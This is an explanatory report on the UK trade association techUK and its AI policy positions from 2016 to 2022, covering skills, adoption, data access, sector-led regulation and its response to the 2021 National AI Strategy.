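# techUK's early AI policy positions and its response to the 2021 UK National AI Strategy

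## What is techUK, and who made UK AI policy before 2023?

techUK is the main trade association of the United Kingdom's technology industry. Companies pay it an annual subscription, and it runs events for them, briefs them on new rules and puts their case to ministers, civil servants and regulators. Between 2016 and the end of 2022, while successive governments worked out a policy on artificial intelligence (AI), techUK answered consultations, hosted meetings and published papers on the subject. Short accounts of what it wanted usually name four things: help with skills, wider adoption of AI, better access to data, and light regulation run by the regulators that already existed for each sector. To test that summary against techUK's own documents, one first has to know whose views the documents carry and which parts of government could act on them.

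### The association and its members

techUK was called Intellect until November 2013, when the business secretary, Vince Cable, relaunched it as what UKTN's *Tech trade body relaunches to connect clusters across Britain* (2013) called a "private sector funded" body. Computer Weekly's *Intellect relaunches as TechUK and targets 500,000 new UK IT jobs* put the membership at about 800 companies, from international IT suppliers to start-ups, and reported that techUK hoped to represent the whole technology sector, not just its members.

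Membership grew slowly after that. In early 2023 techUK reported more than 900 members in *DP5/22*, its reply to a discussion paper on AI from the UK's financial regulators. An undated page on its website lists over 1,000 members, more than 600 of them small or medium-sized. By the end of 2025 it had 1,142.

techUK admits two kinds of member. Any company that provides a digital technology, product, service or application can be a full member; businesses with an interest in the sector, such as law firms, consultancies and accountants, can join as affiliates. Individuals cannot join. The fee depends on a company's UK turnover and the number of its UK staff, so a multinational with a large British business pays far more than a start-up does.

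Those fees provide most of techUK's income. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for 2025 shows income of £11.2 million, of which £9.0 million, or 80%, came from subscriptions. Training, conferences and events brought in £1.5 million and project work £0.7 million. Government bodies supplied about £72,000, well under 1%. The exact shares will have been different in the period covered here, a few years earlier, but techUK was probably no less dependent on its members then. It is a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders and each member would owe at most £1 if it collapsed.

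A Main Board controls techUK, setting its fees and deciding its major public policy priorities. The rules that techUK (2022) published for its boards that December allow up to 36 directors. The board selects up to 24, members elect up to ten from small and medium-sized companies, and the chief executive and finance director hold the other two seats. A nominations committee and then the board must approve even the elected directors, so the board largely chooses its own successors. The appointments techUK (2019) announced that year included directors from Microsoft, SAP, BAE Systems and CGI, an Exeter business school professor, and Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the AI company CognitionX.

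### How techUK arrives at a position

The Main Board normally meets only four times a year, so it is unlikely to settle the wording of a reply on machine learning. Most of that work happens below board level. techUK divides its activity into programmes (21 in recent years), each with a steering board of members, and also runs around 100 working groups.

techUK's steering board for AI was the Data Analytics and AI Leadership Committee, an elected group of people from member companies. Its job was to set the programme's direction and act as a "sounding board" for consultation responses. Vodafone's senior policy manager for data and AI chaired the committee that took office in 2020. The next committee first met in April 2022, chaired by Maria Axente of the accountancy and consulting firm PwC, with a vice-chair from BAE Systems. techUK's *First meeting of new Data Analytics & AI Committee* (2022)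 records that a director from the government's digital department also attended. Such contact was routine, and techUK's *2021 achievements 2022 objectives* lists two workshops in 2021 at which members gave their views directly to the Office for AI, the government's AI policy team, on its plans.

Four people appear repeatedly in techUK's public statements on AI. Sue Daley was its director of technology and innovation and co-chaired the National Data Strategy Forum, which the government created to advise on its data policy. Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive, joined in July 2012 from a body advising on broadband policy and led the change from Intellect to techUK, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Antony Walker*. Katherine Holden ran the work on data analytics and AI, and was an associate director by early 2024. Jacqueline de Rojas was president, a role that includes chairing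 the Main Board.

A techUK statement may reveal only part of what its members thought. The reply to the financial regulators is a useful example because techUK was fairly open about how it was drafted. techUK said that it had consulted members across its work on financial services, AI and digital ethics, but it did not say how many took part or whether any of them disagreed. In response to two of the nineteen questions, it wrote only that members had not expressed a view. Even these answers need to be read with some care. One of the two questions asked whether any regulations stood in the way of safe AI adoption in finance, and techUK had already complained of such a barrier in an earlier answer: AI tools that could guide young investors were "hampered by regulation which classifies the suggestions as advice".

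It is safest to read a document like this as a record of what techUK asked for. It is also fair evidence that no group of influential members objected strongly enough to stop it, but poor evidence of how many members agreed, how much they cared, or what any one of them would have said alone. Members' interests can conflict. For example, a company that sells an AI system would like its customers to be liable when something goes wrong, while the customers, some of whom may also be members, would like the seller to be liable. Wording that both can accept tends to be general. techUK's request for regulation that is "pro-innovation, risk-based and outcomes-focused" is an example, since few firms would ask for the opposite.

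Larger members could also approach the government directly. Microsoft and BAE Systems, which both had people on techUK's board in 2019, each sent their own response to a 2018 government consultation on AI and data ethics. techUK is open about promoting its members' interests. Under its board rules, doing so is part of the board's purpose, and *Policy and Public Affairs*, techUK's review of its work in 2021, lists successful lobbying among the year's achievements, including lobbying to extend the research tax credit to data and cloud computing costs. This doesn't make techUK's arguments wrong, but it is unlikely to look for harms that its members would have to pay to prevent.

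### The government bodies, from 2017 to 2022

The policy that techUK was trying to influence began with the 2017 Industrial Strategy, in which ministers said they wanted Britain to become one of the world's main centres for new work on AI. The AI Sector Deal, an agreement worth nearly £1 billion between the government and the country's AI companies and researchers, followed in April 2018. Ministers also announced three new bodies in 2017 and 2018. Their names are easy to confuse, and their remits overlapped enough that respondents to the 2018 consultation asked ministers to explain what each one did.

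The Office for AI was a team of civil servants shared between the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Its first task was to oversee the Sector Deal, and it was also meant to encourage responsible use of AI through work on data, skills and adoption. It later took charge of AI policy across government. Industry needed to persuade this office more than any other because it drafted policy for ministers, but it had no power over companies. In February 2023 it moved into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which later absorbed it into a larger AI policy directorate.

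The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) had a more ambitious brief. Ministers announced it in 2017, consulted on it for twelve weeks from June 2018 and published their conclusions that November in the UK Government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). They gave it three functions:

- to look ahead for risks, opportunities and gaps in the law;
- to identify good practice and help turn it into codes and standards;
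- to advise the government on what action to take.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation began as an advisory committee of DCMS. It was not very independent at the start, because its staff were the department's civil servants and its chair, Roger Taylor, had to agree each year's work with the secretary of state. It was not a regulator, and most of the hundred or so organisations and individuals who responded to the consultation did not want it to become one. The government did promise to respond to its substantive recommendations within six months.

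The consultation, for which techUK hosted one of the roundtables, also revealed a lasting split between industry and the charities and academics who responded. Some business respondents thought the plans leaned too far towards ethics and away from innovation, and industry preferred voluntary codes and sector-specific frameworks to new regulation. Charities and academics worried that the CDEI was too close to business to challenge bad practice. The UK Government replied that ethics and innovation supported each other, and said it would eventually put the CDEI on a statutory footing to secure its credibility and accountability. It never did. In February 2024 it renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, as techUK's *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI* reported, which removed the word "ethics" from the name.

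The AI Council, which the Sector Deal had promised, followed in 2019. It was a committee of independent experts from industry, universities and the public sector who met every quarter to advise the Office for AI, which acted as its secretariat, and the rest of government. It too could only advise, but its advice carried weight on one occasion. In January 2021 it published an *AI Roadmap* with 16 recommendations. The main one was that the government should write a national AI strategy, which it did eight months later. In that strategy, ministers promised to "renew and strengthen" the council's role, but they wound it up in 2023.

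The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, set out a ten-year plan with three pillars. The first was investment in the long-term needs of AI: skills, research, data, computing power and finance. The second was spreading the benefits of AI to every sector and region, which in practice meant getting more organisations to use it. The third was governance, which covered regulation, technical standards, safety and AI assurance (the checking of AI systems by people who can vouch for them). The four requests that people usually attribute to techUK all fall under these pillars: skills and data under the first, adoption under the second and regulation under the third.

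The strategy postponed decisions on how to regulate AI. The UK Government promised to publish a white paper, a formal statement of policy that often comes before legislation, within about six months, which meant by March 2022. In July 2022 it instead published a shorter policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, and invited comments on it. The white paper followed in March 2023, a year late.

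Parliament and the regulators it had set up still held the power to compel companies, as they had before 2017. The Information Commissioner's Office covered personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority covered much of finance, and other regulators covered areas such as medicines and communications. The three new bodies could only draft, convene and recommend, so they mattered to a trade association that wanted light regulation mainly because of the kind of regulation they would recommend.

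### Technology-specific and sector-led regulation

That depended on a choice that recurs in nearly everything techUK wrote about AI law. If a bank's software rejects someone's loan application, sector-led regulation protects the applicant through rules that apply to lending, whoever or whatever makes the decision. The financial regulator can ask whether the bank treated its customer fairly. Equality law forbids discrimination, and data protection law has provisions on automated decisions. The bank is responsible for the refusal, as it would be if a loan officer had made it.

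Technology-specific regulation imposes duties on the software because it is AI. The law might require its maker to test it for bias before selling it, or to keep records of how it works, and those duties would apply whether the software was used in a hospital or a recruitment agency. The two approaches can be combined. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 applied only to AI, but how strict its duties were depended on how the AI was used.

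techUK was on the sector-led side. In its reply to the financial regulators techUK proposed a test: lawmakers should ask whether AI adds risks beyond those already present without it, and where existing law falls short they should generally amend that law, not build a separate framework. In the loan case this has obvious attractions. The regulator already understands lending, the bank faces one set of rules, and a bank that still uses human loan officers gets no easier treatment than its rival. It also spares everyone the task of defining AI. The government's working definition in 2021, machines that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", took in email spam filters and navigation apps, and hardly anyone wanted to license those.

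Regulating AI sector by sector is difficult because the same software can be used in many sectors. A company that sells similar systems to a bank, an employer and a hospital may face three regulators that interpret fairness differently, and recruitment has no dedicated regulator. techUK acknowledged that several regulators might apply different rules to the same product, and it wanted them to coordinate. Ministers also took mixed positions. In 2018 they wrote that existing law already provided the "essential foundations" for dealing with AI. In the 2021 strategy they wrote that the autonomy of AI systems raises questions of liability, fairness and safety in a way "distinct to AI", a claim that could support technology-specific rules.

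## What did techUK ask for before the National AI Strategy?

techUK already opposed general rules for AI in 2016, but it said far less about regulation that year than about skills. On 12 October a cross-party group of MPs published the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). techUK replied the same day with *UK must take leadership in AI development and implementation* (2016), in which Sue Daley called the digital skills gap "one of the most urgent policy challenges we face today". She put its cost at £2 billion a year, the loss from digital jobs that employers could not fill, and wanted to close it by attracting specialists from abroad and training more people at home. techUK gave no source for the figure. It also covered digital jobs in general, so it is a poor guide to what a shortage of AI specialists was costing.

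techUK's written evidence to the MPs had been more specific. It listed software development, systems design, engineering, programming and data science as the key skills for robotics and AI, and reported that UK technology firms were short of all of them.

Daley ended the statement with one sentence on regulation, saying that the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had echoed techUK's submission in its view that it was not the time for "sector wide regulations". "Sector wide" here meant rules covering the whole field of robotics and AI, as opposed to leaving each sector to its own regulator. The claim was fair, since techUK had warned that over-regulating the technology at that stage risked "stalling or even stifling innovation".

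But the MPs had also said that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social effects of AI had to begin immediately, which techUK's reply left out. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to draw up principles and advise ministers on any regulation needed. It would have sat within the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science.

techUK probably had no objection to such a body. That April techUK had welcomed a similar one, a Council of Data Ethics that the government planned to create in the same institute, because the issues were too big for "neither Government, industry or academia" to handle alone. In its evidence to the MPs it called governance frameworks "vital", since they would provide a way to "ask, discuss and consider" legal and ethical questions. So what techUK meant by governance in 2016 was mainly a place to hold the discussion.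 Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, asked the same inquiry for rather more: frameworks that would establish who is responsible for an autonomous system and how to settle disputes about it.

### Evidence to the House of Lords

The House of Lords began its own AI inquiry in 2017, led by its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In *House of Lords AI Committee Call for Evidence* (2017), techUK told its members that it was already working closely with the peers and would draft a submission with members' help. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), quotes that submission. techUK argued that concerns about AI "are focused around how data is being used in these systems", that data protection law was "already sufficient", and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law due to take effect in May 2018, would strengthen it. It said any other concerns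 should be "fully identified, understood and discussed" before anyone decided whether legislation had a role.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited techUK among the witnesses who thought existing law was sufficient to regulate AI. Witnesses from outside the industry shared this view, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties organisation. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights group, opposed a new AI regulator because it might overlap with existing ones, although another campaign group, Big Brother Watch, wanted one. The committee found several of the arguments against AI-specific regulation persuasive and said that few witnesses had given it a clear idea of what specific regulation to consider.

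Still, techUK's argument had a gap, because data protection law is about personal data and AI can hurt people without misusing any. If a driverless car misreads a junction and hits a cyclist, the question is who pays, and the cyclist's privacy may be intact. The MPs had discussed this problem in 2016, when the Law Society pointed out that leaving it to the courts meant developing the law only after something had gone wrong. techUK proposed discussing such concerns first, but in the passages the peers quoted, it did not suggest what sort of finding would justify a new law.

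Five of the peers visited techUK on 7 December 2017 for a roundtable on small and medium-sized businesses that develop or use AI. Thirty organisations attended besides techUK. Many were large companies, including Google, IBM, Cisco, Oracle, SAP, Accenture and Vodafone, and several were law firms. The published note doesn't attribute remarks to anyone, so it is an imperfect record of what small firms thought.

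Participants agreed with techUK on skills. They said that AI developers were scarce and expensive, that many of the best had come from abroad, and that immigration restrictions were a problem. They also found the apprenticeship levy inflexible and said that many potential customers were not yet using existing technology, let alone AI.

The participants went further than techUK's written evidence on ethics and law. They wanted new frameworks for explaining AI systems' decisions, and they wanted developers to design explanations in from the start because adding them later was difficult or impossible. They expected to need new mechanisms for tracing liability, and many also wanted a code of ethical practice. These were participants' views and not a formal techUK position, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the main concerns were about data and that data protection law already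 dealt with them.

The participants made two other requests that are missing from the usual summary of techUK's positions. They wanted finance for companies trying to grow from about 10 employees to 100, which struggled to raise money because British investors were more cautious than American ones. Many also wanted government departments to look to UK companies first when awarding contracts, which EU rules then restricted. The American multinationals present probably did not press for this. Many participants were also "sharply critical" of Innovate UK, which they thought was serving the AI sector badly.

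When the Lords report came out in April 2018, techUK (2018) praised it. Daley singled out its recommendation to coordinate the growing number of ethical codes so that they would help "businesses looking to do the right thing". She also said, "Ethics alongside regulation, including new data protection rules, has a key role to play."

### Digital ethics

By then techUK had become a leading organiser of the British debate on digital ethics, or how people ought to use data and software, including where the law leaves them free to choose. It held its first Digital Ethics Summit in December 2017 and repeated it every year. Daley recalled in *The fifth techUK Digital Ethics Summit* that techUK had booked a room for seventy people and had to find a much bigger one when more than 300 registered. The partners included the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and the Open Data Institute.

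At that first summit, the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, presented the plan that became the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI. Tim Gardam, the foundation's chief executive, set it out in a speech, *Social well-being and data ethics* (2017). He listed eight organisations that had helped develop the plan, including only one trade association, techUK. He also planned workshops with techUK for early 2018.

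Gardam described three separate spheres. The first was regulation, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) already enforced data protection law. The second was official advice, which would come from the newly announced CDEI. The third would belong to a new body, independent of government and industry, that would study uses of data that are "not unlawful" but could do widespread harm or good. Its model was the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which has influence but no formal powers.

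Medicine is an imperfect comparison because it has regulators that AI lacked. The Nuffield Council works beside bodies such as the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which can refuse a clinic a licence. Without such a regulator, an AI company could ignore ethicists' advice as long as it broke no existing law. Gardam acknowledged another difference, that new medical techniques take a long and careful route to the public while digital products can reach it almost instantly.

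techUK did endorse some demanding principles. Gardam quoted its view that the decisions of intelligent machines should be "auditable, challengeable and ultimately understandable by humans". The MPs had found in 2016 that AI systems could rarely give a reason for a decision, so as a legal requirement this might have kept many of them out of use. techUK put it forward as a principle.

techUK placed ethics "alongside" regulation, and some evidence suggests that it saw ethics as a complement to regulation rather than a substitute. In May 2018 techUK said that it had called for more resources for the ICO, even though the ICO can fine techUK's members. It also wanted the CDEI "up and running as soon as possible".

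The fullest statement of its programme came in February 2019, when techUK (2019) published a paper called *Digital Ethics in 2019* with eight actions:

1. make the debate relevant and valuable to people;
2. involve the public across the whole UK;
3. show that ethics is having an effect;
4. consider digital ethics as a whole, not just the ethics of AI;
5. coordinate the various initiatives;
6. build ethics into business decisions;
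7. ensure that regulators have the capability and capacity to consider ethics;
8. keep the UK involved in the international debate.

Antony Walker wanted to move ethics "out of the conference room and into the Board room". techUK did not ask for a new law in any of its eight actions. Only the seventh concerned regulators, and it was about equipping the existing ones.

techUK probably meant ethics to complement existing law and, at least for the time being, to substitute for new law on AI. The only regulation that Daley named in April 2018 was data protection law, which techUK had already called sufficient. There was a reasonable case for waiting. If even the witnesses who wanted regulation could seldom say what it should contain, a few years of organised argument might help to work that out. The weakness of this approach is that voluntary ethics can help the businesses Daley described as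 looking to do the right thing, but does little about the others.

Ministers were broadly sympathetic. At the second summit, in December 2018, the digital minister, Margot James, said that "the best solutions, by far" would be voluntary ones (*Margot James' speech at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit*). But she did not rule out all legislation, and she promised a white paper on online harms in the same speech.

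### Dealings with the CDEI and the AI Council

techUK was involved with the CDEI from the beginning. In *Consultation on Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018), it told members that it would respond to the government's plans, and gave most of the work to its Digital Ethics working group. Members had two weeks, until 27 June, to offer their views. The roundtable that techUK hosted was one of six, and the other hosts included the Confederation of British Industry and the consumer group Which?.

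The UK Government's summary of the replies attributed most opinions to broad groups such as business or academia. We therefore can't assume that techUK was among the companies that found the plans too focused on ethics, and its public statements suggest it was not.

Neither the CDEI nor the AI Council seems to have had a techUK employee as a member. When the CDEI refreshed its advisory board in September 2021, techUK was "delighted to see member organisations represented" and named three new appointees, from VMware, Twitter and Visa. It would surely have mentioned one of its own staff. The AI Council had twenty members when it published its *AI Roadmap* in January 2021, and none is listed as working for techUK.

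techUK had a closer connection to the AI Council through its own board. In 2019 it announced the appointment of Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the council, as a director. That appointment may have ended before the Roadmap appeared, and even if she held both posts, she did not necessarily speak for techUK on the council. Another council member, Christopher Bishop, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, and Microsoft also had a director on techUK's board in 2019. These links would have made it easy for techUK to be heard, but they are not evidence that it wrote the council's advice.

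### The AI Roadmap

techUK's formal contribution to the Roadmap was a small one. techUK's *AI Council publish AI Roadmap report* counted techUK among more than 450 people who had given feedback. The UK AI Council described that group a little differently, as the people who had answered an open call in October 2019 to join its wider network, and thanked them for contributions that included views on the Roadmap. It named 32 of them, none from techUK.

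The Roadmap organised its recommendations under four themes. Katherine Holden responded for techUK with four priorities of her own.

| Theme of the Roadmap | Some of what the UK AI Council recommended | Holden's priority |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and innovation | Long-term public funding; an Alan Turing Institute with a presence across the UK | More research and development |
| Skills and diversity | Ten years of high-level AI training; AI and data literacy for everyone | Digital skills |
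| Data, infrastructure and public trust | Better access to data; public scrutiny of automated decisions | Robust data infrastructure |
| National, cross-sector adoption | More confident buyers; support for start-ups; more capable public purchasing | Adoption across sectors |

The two lists match closely, except that Holden mentioned neither diversity nor public trust. These omissions are weak evidence of what techUK cared about, because the comment was only two paragraphs long and techUK had spent three years running events on trust.

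Holden's priorities include skills, adoption and data, three of the four requests that people usually attribute to techUK. The fourth, light regulation, is missing, and research and development takes its place. She listed regulation, along with research, data governance and ethics, among the areas where the UK was "building on a position of strength". techUK was evidently content with the existing rules and saw no need to campaign about them.

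The UK AI Council also counted regulation among the country's strengths, but still asked for "strong but flexible legislation" and capable regulators with enough resources. It warned that automating public services put the rights of the poorest people especially at risk, and suggested giving independent ethics committees a role in that work. Holden's comment included nothing similar, although techUK had wanted better-equipped regulators in 2019.

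The council also took up both requests that small firms had made at the 2017 roundtable. It reported that AI companies struggled to stay British-owned when they raised later, larger rounds of investment, and it wanted public bodies to get better at buying AI, often from smaller suppliers. Holden's four priorities included neither finance nor procurement. She stressed that ministers should act on the recommendations "at pace", and fit them to the pandemic recovery and the government's promise to "level up" poorer regions.

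## How did techUK respond to the National AI Strategy?

techUK had a part in the strategy several months before ministers published it. In the AI Council's *Minutes* (2021) for 18 May, techUK appears with the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) and the start-up network Tech Nation as a partner for a series of planned events. Officials wanted the final document to rest on good evidence, and they also wanted to "build awareness and support" among people who worked on AI. So the events were partly consultation and partly publicity.

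A workshop that techUK and the Office for AI arranged for 15 July was probably one of them. Sana Khareghani, the head of the office, was scheduled to present the plans for half an hour and take questions for 25 minutes. Participants were then to spend 45 minutes in groups discussing what was stopping businesses and public bodies from adopting AI. The three groups covered smart cities, infrastructure and manufacturing; life sciences and natural resources; and security and telecommunications. Finance and retail had no group of their own, although people could ask to discuss other sectors when they registered.

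The Office for AI had said it particularly wanted to hear about barriers to adoption. techUK had already named adoption as a priority in January, so it is hard to tell whether the Office influenced techUK or techUK influenced the Office.

### The statement of 22 September

On the day ministers launched the strategy, techUK posted *UK National AI Strategy launched today* (2021), which summarised the strategy and commented on six of its measures. techUK raised no concerns about five of them.

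The first of these concerned AI adoption. The Office for AI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, planned a joint programme to develop AI outside London and the South East, in sectors that made little use of it, such as energy and farming. techUK wanted the government to work with industry to identify the sectors most in need of AI, and to provide guidance that organisations of any size could easily follow.

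A new National AI Research and Innovation Programme would coordinate researchers and help them take their work to market. techUK welcomed the programme because it thought UK research and development policy neglected development. It suggested more regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, and pointed to the one the ICO already ran.

The government also promised a review of whether British researchers and companies had enough computing power. techUK asked for long-term investment in high-performance and quantum computing. It reported that the review would also consider environmental effects, but gave no view on them.

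The AI Standards Hub was a pilot scheme to coordinate British work on international technical standards, which are mostly voluntary specifications that industry helps to write. techUK saw a chance to "promote and export" good regulatory practice from British bodies. It gave the ICO and the CDEI as examples, although the CDEI was not a regulator.

On intellectual property, techUK only described the coming consultation on copyright and patents. Its members turned out to disagree about the consultation's most contentious question.

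Jacqueline de Rojas, techUK's president, called the strategy an opportunity and said the government must now put it into practice so that businesses and communities everywhere could adopt AI. techUK returned to the obstacles to adoption in a London Tech Week discussion, *Watch now* (2021). The speakers included the deputy head of the Office for AI and a vice-president of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

### The disagreement over regulation

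techUK raised an objection about the sixth measure, the white paper on regulation. Chris Philp, a minister at the digital department, had said that the government would keep regulatory intervention "to a minimum" and use existing structures where possible, but the strategy was less definite about this approach.

In the National AI Strategy, the UK Government gave four reasons for leaving AI to sector regulators. First, the harms of AI were hard to separate from other harms. Second, a general law could not deal with the detail of every use. Third, regulators were already responding, and could do so faster than ministers could agree a regime for all sectors. Fourth, the effects of AI were mixed up with other changes, such as the dominance of large online platforms.

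But the government listed four problems with the sector-led approach. Regulators might make contradictory demands. Their remits might overlap while some issues fell between them. Regulation might concentrate on data protection when the harms of AI were much broader. International standards might overtake anything the UK did alone. Ministers concluded they had to ask whether the approach was still adequate, or whether there was a case for "greater cross-cutting AI regulation". The point about data protection was awkward for techUK, which had told the House of Lords that concerns about AI were mostly about data and that data protection law was sufficient.

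techUK replied that technology-specific regulation would be "undesirable and impractical for a myriad of reasons", and didn't give any of them. It then said it would work with the Office for AI on alternatives, and the one it named was "additional cross-sector principles or rules that are specific to AI". Taken literally, the two sentences conflict, since a rule that is specific to AI is technology-specific whoever enforces it. techUK probably meant to reject a single AI law, like the one the European Commission had proposed that April, while remaining open to some common rules for existing regulators to apply.

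That position is coherent, but less absolute than "undesirable and impractical" suggests. The government had put forward three main options: removing unnecessary burdens, keeping the sector-led approach, or adding cross-sector principles or rules. techUK mentioned the most interventionist of the three as its example.

techUK's *Data* (2021), its reply two months later to a consultation on data protection law, may explain its objection. techUK argued that fairness means different things for a self-driving car and a supply-chain forecast, even if both use the same machine-learning techniques. A single definition in data protection law would therefore fit some uses badly. techUK wanted sector experts to judge the riskier uses.

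The CBI (2021), which speaks for businesses in general, also responded on the day the strategy was published, with a much shorter comment. Susannah Odell, its head of digital policy, asked ministers to deliver the promised £22 billion for research and development, stressed public trust, and called for "proportionate and joined-up regulation". She did not object to cross-cutting rules, and "joined-up" could imply some sympathy with the government's worries about inconsistency.

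### What techUK left out

techUK's statement has no item on skills or access to data, two of the four requests that people usually attribute to it. The strategy had plenty on both. The UK Government reported over 110,000 vacancies for AI and data science jobs in 2020, and found that a lack of suitable candidates had affected the business plans of half the firms it surveyed. It promised new visa routes, training courses of up to 16 weeks for adults, and research into the skills that employees need to use AI at work. On data, it promised a framework for its own role in making data more available across the economy, and would consider which government datasets to publish for use in AI models.

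techUK described its list as a summary of "some of the major announcements", so the omissions don't prove that it had lost interest. Katherine Holden had named both subjects as priorities in January. The CBI's comment did not mention either of them.

Still, techUK's other policy documents on AI and data from these two years contain little about skills. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on privacy and digital data, techUK mentioned in passing that it wanted organisations to have "the right tools, and skills to share and use data more effectively". This request was about handling data in general and was much weaker than techUK's 2016 campaign on the digital skills gap.

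techUK also left out the strategy's passage on long-term risk. This concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The government said its first concern was with systems that already existed, but it took "the firm stance" that it had to watch how the technology developed, "take seriously the possibility of AGI" and steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". It added that worry about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

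The government planned to set up teams within six months to anticipate safety problems. In the longer term, it would work with defence, national security and leading researchers to find out how the public sector could "mitigate catastrophic risks". Either plan might eventually have affected techUK's members, some of which were developing advanced AI.

One omission deserves little weight, especially as the CBI made the same one, but techUK knew how quickly some of the technology was improving. In its November reply on data protection, it pointed out that language models gained a "richer, more nuanced understanding of language" from more parameters, data and training time, and cited a new model from NVIDIA and Microsoft with 530 billion parameters. techUK presented this as a commercial opportunity for the UK and did not discuss where it might lead.

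### Access to personal data

That reply contains the most detailed views techUK gave on data during the period. The government was consulting on changes to the UK's version of the GDPR, which it could amend now that the UK had left the European Union. techUK "somewhat" agreed that organisations should be able to use personal data more freely to train and test AI, with appropriate safeguards.

techUK was keener on a change to the rules on "legitimate interests". These rules let an organisation use personal data without consent if a balancing test shows that its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The government proposed a list of purposes that would no longer need the test. techUK strongly supported the idea and suggested additions, including fraud detection, identity checks and customising services to users' preferences. Customising services could cover much ordinary online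 business. But techUK thought people should keep their right to object, even when a purpose was on the list.

One listed purpose was correcting bias in AI systems. techUK argued that leaving out sensitive information, such as ethnic origin or gender, does not guarantee a system will treat people equally. For example, a recruitment system might favour men because of patterns in their employment histories, and its developer would struggle to notice without knowing which applicants were men. techUK therefore wanted a clear legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias, with safeguards to stop companies from using the data for anything else.

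On other proposals, techUK favoured regulation. A government taskforce had recommended abolishing Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people and gives them ways to challenge those decisions. techUK strongly disagreed, calling the article "an important protection for citizens" and saying it had found no desire among its members to remove it.

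It also had business reasons to keep the protection. If the UK dropped it, foreign regulators might restrict the use of their citizens' data in British AI systems. Many companies do not record their customers' nationality, so they could not easily separate out the affected data.

techUK did want to narrow Article 22. It supported raising the threshold at which people could ask for a review, and argued that personalised advertising and retail offers, for instance, have no legal effects on anyone. This would have kept the right while reducing the number of decisions it covered.

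In *Evolving the UK's approach to data protection* (2021), a summary of its reply, techUK also opposed letting organisations charge people who ask to see their own data. It strongly opposed giving ministers the power to approve the ICO's codes of practice, which it thought would undermine the regulator's independence. techUK wanted its members to have more freedom to use data, but only within a regulatory system that people at home and governments abroad would trust. That trust mattered commercially because so many of its members moved data across borders.

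### Access to copyrighted works

Copyright was harder for techUK because its members were on both sides of the issue. Training an AI system on books, articles or databases usually involves copying them. British law had an exception for this copying, called text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In late 2021 the Intellectual Property Office asked whether to change this. The options ranged from keeping the law as it was or improving licensing to letting anyone mine works they could lawfully access, for any purpose, with no opt-out for copyright owners.

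In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2022), techUK declined to rank the options for text and data mining because its members had "diverse views". Some said that mining was only an automated way to read material an organisation already had access to, so it should not need another licence. They wanted more training data, and a few pointed to permissive laws in Singapore and Japan, though techUK noted that content industries made up a smaller share of those economies than of the UK's. Other members had invested in building databases and feared that a broad exception would let competitors profit from them.

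techUK was at least frank about the split, which it could have covered up with a vague call for balance. It did take a position of its own on one detail: if copyright owners could opt out, they should not be able to do so retroactively, because removing data after training had begun would be difficult and expensive.

Members disagreed less about the consultation's other questions. techUK wanted to keep copyright protection for works that computers generate without a human author, and it opposed naming AI systems as inventors on patents. Ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it considered any change premature because AI was "still not that far advanced".

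Ministers chose the broadest option for text and data mining in 2022, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *UKIPO proposes new permissive exception for commercial text and data mining*. They did not implement it, and the government later consulted on much the same question. By then techUK (2025) backed a broad exception and complained of a "regrettable lack of appetite from rights holders" to engage. techUK (2026) was still asking for measures to encourage text and data mining when it rejected the recommendations of a House of Lords committee in March 2026. So "better access to data" fairly summarises what techUK wanted for personal data in 2021, but techUK had not yet taken that position on copyrighted works.

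### The claim that AI could add 10% to GDP

techUK's case for adoption was largely economic, and in January 2023 MPs questioned a number that it relied on. The exchange is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Holden told the MPs that AI "could" make UK GDP 10% higher by the end of 2030. Adoption was still at an early stage, she said: about 30% of businesses in finance and law used some form of AI, against 12% in retail and hospitality.

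Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, called this "quite a remarkable claim". He pointed out that it meant about an extra 1% of growth a year for eight years, in a country that had struggled to grow much faster than 1.5%. (With compounding it is closer to 1.2%.) Holden replied that the figure came from research for the government, and that the UK could make quick gains if it got AI regulation right. Bell then asked how much AI had contributed to growth so far, and she didn't know. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked her to write with the source of the 10% figure and an answer to Bell's second question, and she agreed.

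Her description fits PwC's *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment* (2021), a report for the business department. The government's web page for the study, *The potential impact of AI on UK employment*, says that AI and "related technologies such as robots, drones and autonomous vehicles" could boost the economy by 2030, "perhaps by as much as 10% of GDP". Holden's "could" preserved some of this caution, but she did not mention that 10% was an upper figure or that it covered technologies other than AI.

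The study was mainly about jobs, and the 10% probably comes from forecasts that PwC began publishing in June 2017. If so, the growth was forecast over about thirteen years, at roughly 0.7% a year. That is easier to believe than the rate Bell calculated, but it makes his second question more important. If AI had added little by 2023, growth would have to be faster in the remaining years to make up the difference. UK productivity growth was still weak in mid-2026, which leaves even less time.

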